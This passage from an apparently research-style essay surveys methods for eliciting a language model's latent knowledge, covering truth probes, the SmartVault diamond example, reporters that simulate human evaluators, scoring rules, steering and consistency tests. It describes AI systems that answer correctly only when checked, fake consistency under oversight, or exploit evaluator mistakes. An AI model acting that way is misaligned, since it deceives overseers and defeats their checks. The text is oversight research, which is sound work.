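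Mahbub and colleagues got separate sets of coherent answers for Democrats and Republicans from one model, which fits Huben's argument. However, their prompts named the group, which is the exception Burns allowed for.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) raises a problem for both sides because it finds that the direction representing truth varies. The direction emerges in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Its performance changes with task difficulty, and even simple instructions to evaluate correctness alter it significantly. If truth has no single direction, a list of candidates found on simple facts may not include one that works for complicated arguments, and checks can only select from the candidates on the list.

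We think the critics are probably right that a model can represent many coherent points of view. But this dispute affects the number of labels needed less than one might expect. Going from Burns's eight candidates to Roger's million raises that number from 67 to 185, and even 2³⁰⁰ candidates would need only about 2,100. A much more serious problem arises if d is zero.

### When people can check only the easy questions

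The formula requires a random sample of all the questions we care about, but in practice people can often check only the easy ones. In that case, d is the fraction of easy questions that a rival gets wrong.

One possible labelling gives each question the answer a careful human would believe. If easy questions are those that careful humans answer correctly, this labelling is right on all of them. It therefore passes every check on easy questions with probability 1, however many we make, even though it may be wrong on half of the hard questions. The checks are thus invariant to replacing the true labels on hard questions with what careful humans would believe. This replacement doesn't lower a logical consistency score either if those beliefs are coherent with each other and with the easy answers.

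Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One part, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can also produce a good video. The predictor has to account for the tampering to predict that video correctly, so its computation must contain information about the missing diamond.

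To get at this information, people could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They can supply labels for cases they understand. At least two different reporters would fit all those labels:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, for instance, the translator searches those positions for a diamond.
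- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A robber visibly takes the diamond | no | no | no | yes |
| A robber tampers with the camera clumsily | no | no | no | yes |
| A robber tampers with the camera undetectably | no | no | yes | no |

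The two reporters have the same loss on the first three rows, and adding more cases of the same sort would not change that. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues examine remedies with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a conceivable situation where it would fail. They want a method that works however training shapes the model.

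One way to improve the labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one that an observer overlooks. The observer will be fooled, and a reporter that simulates this observer will give the same wrong answer, which contradicts the operator's label. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred weaknesses would fit the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

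AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. The rival then becomes "what a human with the best available assistance would believe". This may still differ from the truth, because training a network on data could be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that also makes it understandable to people. Alternatively, people could adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond. Each improvement in the labels reveals the previous rival's errors on some checked questions, but a better-informed rival with d = 0 can replace it.

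Other remedies leave the two reporters fitting the labels equally well and instead penalise a property that the human simulator is likely to have.

| What to penalise | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A translator needs only a dictionary, but a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The dictionary may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
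| Computation time | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating human reasoning may be cheap on the training cases |
| Use of the predictor's final steps | A simulator has to wait for the predicted video | If a robber disables the camera first and steals only when undetectable, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out whether the theft happens |
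| Working with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator could test for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

Christiano and colleagues also propose penalizing inconsistency across situations. If two cases are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in one and hidden in the other, a human simulator reports tampering only in the obvious case, which should look suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter that learns to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. They suspect that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. The invariance arguments in earlier sections support this suspicion for the simpler objectives there. But Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight, and some check might make faking consistency take much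 more computation than answering honestly.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another proposal, which is to train a reporter that is *not* useful for predicting what people will believe. In one version, a second model tries to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and the reporter is penalised if they help. A human simulator's activations should help a great deal, but a direct translator's would also help in most cases, because people usually believe the truth about things they can check. The penalty would therefore have to be quite precise.

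These are worst-case arguments, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible. Ordinary models may be easier. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studied models trained to give something other than the truth in certain contexts. In the middle layers, probes fitted to easy examples generalised well to hard ones, and probes fitted in truthful contexts generalised well to untruthful ones. This is evidence that simple probes don't always learn the simulator. But researchers can measure such generalisation only on hard examples whose answers they know, so we can't infer from it how probes would do on questions beyond human knowledge. Canavan and colleagues also found that adding easy labels to CCS helped only partly when a dataset contained salient distractions.

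### An impossibility theorem and its limits

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the SmartVault argument into theorems. It defines an honest answer as the one that an agent's own model of the world makes most probable. An agent is "robustly capable" if it behaves optimally for its objective under every change in its environment. The paper replaces the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct, whether the evaluator is a person or an automatic process.

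In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss subtle, deliberately hidden faults. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among robustly capable agents may return the evaluation simulator, which predicts the verdict, even if no training label is wrong.

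The situation is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a pattern the agent can learn. Every robustly capable agent is then provably an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose people train a weather-reporting system against a wind gauge that has jammed at zero. During a gale, the system gets a full score for answering "no wind" and a lower score for reporting the gale.

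Like the theorems about CCS, the result for perfect labels shows that a bad outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is. It doesn't apply to a method that somehow favors honest agents over evaluation simulators. The result for mistaken labels is stronger, but it concerns ideal agents that exploit every regularity in their feedback, and a real system may be too simple to learn the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the people and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This excludes the case where the agent has no concept of a diamond, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a central difficulty.

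### Letting events provide the answers

Sometimes nobody needs to know the answer in advance because a later observation reveals it. Friedl and colleagues mention the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody knowingly observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position.

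A scoring rule turns such outcomes into feedback. Under the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, a forecast p costs

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens costs 0.01. Its flip, 0.1, costs 0.81. The global flip is therefore not an invariance of this score, because y comes from the world and doesn't change when someone changes the forecasts.

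One event can mislead, since unlikely things happen. If the event has a true probability q, the average cost of forecasting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the average cost is lowest when p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if reporting the true probability minimises the average cost, and *strictly proper* if no other forecast does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper. This is how four forecasters fare on an event with a 90 percent chance of happening:

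| Forecast | Cost if it happens | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 (the flip) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

All four can belong to a coherent set of probabilities, so a Dutch book can't separate them, but observed outcomes can. Flipping a correct forecast from q to 1 − q raises its average squared error by (2q − 1)², which is zero only when q is 0.5 and the flip changes nothing.

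The number of events needed depends on how far apart the forecasts are. For events like the one in the table, five independent outcomes are enough to rank 0.9 above its flip with 99 percent probability. But if the true probability is 0.6 and the rival always forecasts 0.5, their average scores differ by only 0.01, and it takes roughly 520 independent events to reach the same confidence. Events that share a cause, such as many stock prices on one day, provide fewer independent checks than there are events.

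Unlike labels for easy questions, outcomes can also expose a forecaster that imitates careful humans, as long as some of the events surprise them.

However, we learn about outcomes through observations, which can mislead. The SmartVault's predictor already learns from outcomes, because people can compare each predicted video with the real one. A forecast that the camera will show a diamond gets a perfect score if the camera shows one, even if the diamond is gone. Someone could get a good label for that case by walking into the vault and examining the diamond, but the label would be only as trustworthy as the examination, which a convincing enough fake would pass.

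### Questions that outcomes cannot reach

Some questions never resolve, or resolve too late. Nobody will count the stars in the Milky Way, and we can't check a forecast for the year 2100 in time to choose between two systems today. We could select the system with the best record on short-term forecasts and hope that its accuracy carries over to long-term ones. This again relies on generalisation, here from short-term questions to long-term ones rather than from easy questions to hard ones.

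Counterfactual questions have no observable outcome. If the SmartVault carries out plan A, nobody sees what plan B would have done. When people choose plans according to a system's forecasts, the system can be wrong about every plan they reject without lowering its score. Choosing some plans at random would help, because any plan might then be carried out and its outcome observed. But nobody would choose at random among plans that might destroy the diamond, and accurate forecasts matter most for those plans.

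Outcomes can't settle normative questions either, but for a different reason. They can help determine how a gun law affects the number of deaths, but not how to weigh those deaths against a right to bear arms. No event shows which weighting is right, so the Brier score has no y. We could use a later vote or opinion poll as y, but that would train the system to predict opinion.

A system may also answer correctly whenever someone will eventually check the answer, and otherwise tell people what they would like to hear. It then gets the same score as a system that is always correct. This needn't involve any plan to deceive. A system that has learned to predict later reports and one that has learned to tell the truth can differ only where no accurate report will ever appear.

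Random checks are a partial remedy. If people randomly select which answers to check only after the system has given them, it can't adjust its answers to the selection. The checked questions are a fair sample of the questions people could check, so the calculation for labels applies. A system that is wrong on 10 percent of checkable questions has about a 1 in 180,000 chance of passing 115 checks without a mistake. But the sample can't include questions that nobody could check. If the system can recognise those questions, its record on checkable ones is evidence about them only if we assume that it answers both kinds in the same way.

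## Breaking the tie with facts about the model itself

Researchers can examine a model's activations on any question, including questions whose answers nobody can check. If the model represented truth in some recognisable way, they could use that to choose between labellings where they have no checked answers. This works only if rival labellings, such as Alice's beliefs or popular opinion, lack the same property, so researchers have to test each proposal against them.

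### Hidden factors and a rotation

A closely related problem in machine learning is recovering the hidden factors behind a dataset, such as the position and colour of objects in images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data alone, without assumptions about both the learning method and the data.

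A rotation shows why. Suppose position z₁ and colour z₂ are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud, and turning the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new factors:

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Both z₁′ and z₂′ have variance ½(1 + 1) = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Because a rotated normal cloud is still normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. A model that starts from z₁′ and z₂′, rotates them back and draws the picture will produce the same images equally often, although each of its factors mixes position and colour. The rotation is therefore an invariance of any score that depends only on the images. The theorem extends this to independent factors whose cloud isn't round, and gives infinitely many such transformations.

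Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

### What a side variable adds

An extra observation can remove the rotation. The idea comes from independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) uses a side variable u, such as the time of each recording, to separate signals even after complicated mixing. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to variational autoencoders, a widely used family of neural networks.

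Suppose we know whether each image was taken by day or at night. By day the variances of z₁ and z₂ are 1 and 4, and at night they are 4 and 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance is ½(1 − 4) = −1.5 by day and +1.5 at night. If we assume that the real factors are independent both by day and at night, we can reject the rotated pair. The only rotations we can't reject are those by a multiple of 90 degrees, which just swap the factors or reverse their signs.

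The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues covers far more complicated mixing than rotation. For n factors with k changeable parameters each, it requires nk + 1 suitably different values of u, so two factors that change only in variance require three. In a simulation with 40 time segments, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the real ones, while three methods without a side variable failed. But if u only shifts the averages of normally distributed factors, the data still can't rule out a rotation, because the averages rotate with the factors. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that these guarantees assume unlimited data.

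The neighbouring text could play the part of u for truth. Lampinen and colleagues cite controlled experiments by Ravfogel and others in which a direction for truth emerged because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. However, Alice's opinions also tend to appear near each other, and so do popular ones. The date of a text looks more useful for distinguishing truth from popular opinion, since popular opinion about whales has changed over the centuries, but it would not distinguish truth from what experts believe today.

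The theorem's assumptions also fit truth badly. The hidden factors must be independent once u is known, but truth and popular opinion agree on most statements whatever the date. The factors must also be continuous, but a statement is either true or false. Even if the theorem did apply, it would return unnamed factors, any of which might be reversed, so someone would still have to work out which factor was truth and which end of it meant "true".

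### Four criteria for a belief

A different approach starts from what a belief does. A representation can meet each of the four criteria of Herrmann and Levinstein, mentioned earlier, to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the labels read from it are mostly right on subjects where the model should know the answers.
- *Coherence*: the labels roughly obey logic or probability, extend to compound sentences and survive rewording.
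- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Popular opinion can meet the first three. Testing accuracy takes settled, unambiguous facts, and on those most people are right. For coherence, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* points out that any property P of a sentence x satisfies

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

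If P is "widely believed", a probe can therefore pass the negation test by reading a sentence as "true and widely believed" and its negation as "false or not widely believed". Uniformity doesn't help much either, because people have opinions on every subject.

Use is different because it concerns what the model does with a feature as well as which labels the feature gives. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it with a test for grammar. If we edit a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word it predicts should change from "are" to "is". Beliefs are harder to test this way because their effect depends on the model's goal. The same accurate belief can help a model inform people or mislead them.

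### Changing a feature to see what happens

Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and we ask where to go to see the national parliament. It answers "Sydney". We then shift its activations so that the feature we are testing marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false. If the model now names another city, it was probably relying on that feature. To design this test, we need to know something about how capitals and parliaments are connected, but not which city is the capital.

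The test would give the same result for a model that correctly believed the answer was Canberra. It tests for what the model believes, which may be false, so it is more useful for detecting lies than for finding correct answers.

The usual method, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the activations at one or more layers. A large enough push in any direction can change the output, so the experiment needs controls. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It ranks the effect of the chosen direction among the effects of steps of the same length along control directions. It also steers along the direction in which the model's own answers vary, to check that the method can detect an effect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the change in the probability of correct words with the change for random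 words, so that a general disturbance doesn't count as evidence.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for truth directions in several domains, including definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Some directions worked across all domains and others in only one. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along both kinds on 1,024 factual questions, and measured

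log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer of the same type)

| Direction | Average change | Change where the model was most confident in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to one domain | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

A change of 0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 percent, so the effects are small. Steering did almost nothing where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. It seems to have strengthened what the model already believed without correcting its mistakes, as we would expect from a representation of belief.

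The general direction best meets the uniformity criterion, yet steering along it made the answers slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that it may be a blend of the specific directions that the model uses to produce its answers. They also suspect that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If the first explanation is right, no single direction in this model meets all four criteria, and a search for one would return a direction that is useful for monitoring but that the model doesn't use.

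A single direction can also miss most of the information relevant to a particular question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) examined 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly. Replacing activations with ones specific to each question reversed more than half of the answers, but using one average direction for all the questions reversed only 8 (19 percent).

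*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) applies a stricter standard by also checking that an edit doesn't change recommendations that should stay the same. It compares an edited language model with an ideal Bayesian assistant that has received the same change of belief. The ideal assistant changes its recommendation in 31 to 38 percent of cases, and the language model should change its recommendation only in those cases. Editing one layer, or only four tokens, changed few recommendations, so the belief had to be replaced across many tokens and layers. Stronger edits produced more correct changes but also more incorrect ones. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a belief.

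Popular opinion is still a problem because it helps a model predict what people write, so an intervention on a feature for popular opinion should change the model's output too. To separate this feature from one for the model's own belief, we could push "heavy objects fall faster" towards true, then ask the model to predict when a dropped ball will land and how people will answer a survey. Intervening on the belief feature should change the first prediction, and intervening on the popular opinion feature should change the second. Ying and colleagues used only factual questions, on which the two features would mostly have the same effect.

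The use criterion doesn't even single out beliefs. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to representations of emotion in language models and finds stronger evidence for use than for the other three, although emotions aren't true or false.

Checking any of these methods requires models whose beliefs researchers already know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification tended to select beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A causal test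 would need the same kind of validation, although these detectors are not causal tests.

### Is truth the simplest consistent labelling?

Truth may be simpler than the alternatives. Suppose a model stores the correct answers to 1,000 questions, and a person is wrong about 100 of them. Describing that person's answers takes about 464 more bits, to specify which 100 to change. A model with limited capacity might therefore represent truth first and other people's views as lists of exceptions.

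But the same list of 100 questions also turns the wrong answers back into the right ones. If the model stores the wrong answers first, the true labelling takes 464 more bits to describe. A list of exceptions therefore doesn't show which labelling is simpler. To find out, we have to compare how many bits each one takes to describe without reference to the other.

Simplicity favors truth over arbitrary errors, because a few laws of nature determine many facts. But real errors often follow simple rules too. Alice could have made both of hers by assuming that sea animals with fins are fish and that a country's best-known city is its capital. Both rules are right in many cases. Correct rules would need exceptions for whales and Australia, so Alice's view is simpler than the truth.

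Simplicity also depends on the language of description. Qiu and colleagues measure it with a pretrained language model, which gives familiar answers short descriptions and so reintroduces supervision from human text. For a linear probe, the simplest feature to find is usually a prominent direction in the activations, which need not be simple in any other sense. We think simplicity is reasonably good at ruling out elaborate or random falsehoods but does little to rule out oversimplifications, which are common in what people believe.

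### What stays the same when the wording changes

Whales are mammals in every language, whoever is speaking. Opinions vary with the speaker, and features such as an added word vary with the prompt. Requiring a label to stay the same across such changes should therefore remove many rivals. If g turns a statement into another version with the same meaning, the requirement is

l(g(s)) = l(s)

With five wordings each of the statements about copper, whales and Canberra, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 labellings. Requiring every wording of a statement to get the same label leaves 2³ = 8, one for each way of labelling the original three. Alice's labelling is among them, because she thinks whales are fish however the statement is worded. Requiring the same label across translations can likewise expose a misconception found only in French text, but not one that people share across languages.

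The requirement does rule out some bad features. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied a direction that separated honest from dishonest activations almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.9997, where 0.5 is chance. On reworded questions the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model architectures, so the direction evidently depended on the phrasing.

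A feature that passes may still reflect the model's opinion. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026), a truth probe on Llama-3.1 matched the model's own answers with an F1 score (a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 or 0.94, whether the labels were "true" and "false", "valid" and "invalid", or "yes" and "no". Its score against the correct answers was 0.86. The gap was wider for Gemma-2, where the scores were 0.90 and 0.72 respectively.

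*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stability can also come from familiarity. This makes stability less useful for separating truth from popular myths, which are also familiar.

Coherence can also come from ignoring the question. *JevBench* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities stay coherent when a question changes in form. It includes a reference model that gives every possible answer the same probability. This model scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, with accuracy at chance. Flattening any model's probabilities while keeping their order moves it towards that score without changing its accuracy.

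Changing the speaker is a harder test. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed a true and a false answer to each question after the same description of the character. Many of the eight existing probes failed to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. A new probe, trained on simple facts that included answers that violated an instruction, did best overall.

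This is good evidence that a model's ordinary view of a subject can still be read while the model plays another character. But von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, and they discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. On the remaining questions, the assistant's belief matches the truth, so the test can't distinguish between them.

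A direction that is stable under one test may still reverse under another. Lampinen and colleagues first found a "factuality" direction that reversed when they told the model it was opposite day and gave it a few examples. They then included opposite-day prompts in the training data and found a direction that withstood this. As described earlier, that second direction reversed on questions about the model's consciousness. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth.

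If a model represents truth differently in different contexts, as Poulis and colleagues also found, requiring one stable direction may rule out truth and keep something cruder. Complete stability is also undesirable, because a model should update its beliefs when it learns something new in a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open what rules those updates should follow.

### Candidate tie-breakers compared

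The table also includes the checked answers and observed outcomes discussed earlier.

| Tie-breaker | Invariance it removes | Rivals that remain | Assumption it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers | Changing labels on the kinds of question people can check | What a careful person would believe | The feature works the same way on questions nobody can check |
| Observed outcomes | Flipping or otherwise changing forecasts of observed events | What observers will report | Observations are accurate, and accuracy carries over to unobserved events |
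| Side variable | Blending hidden factors, as a rotation does | The same factors reordered or reversed | The factors are independent given the side variable, which changes them in enough ways |
| Uniformity | Reversing what a feature means in one subject only | Popular opinion, or Alice's view of everything | The model represents truth in the same way across subjects |
| Causal role | Exchanging a feature the model uses for an unused one with equally consistent labels | The model's mistaken beliefs, and its beliefs about what people think | We know how a change of belief should affect the output |
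| Simplicity | Exchanging a simple labelling for an equally consistent but complicated one | Oversimplifications, such as Alice's two rules | Truth has the shortest description in the chosen language |
| Stability | Changing the label of one wording but not another | Any fixed opinion, or equal probabilities for every answer | The model represents truth in the same way in every context |
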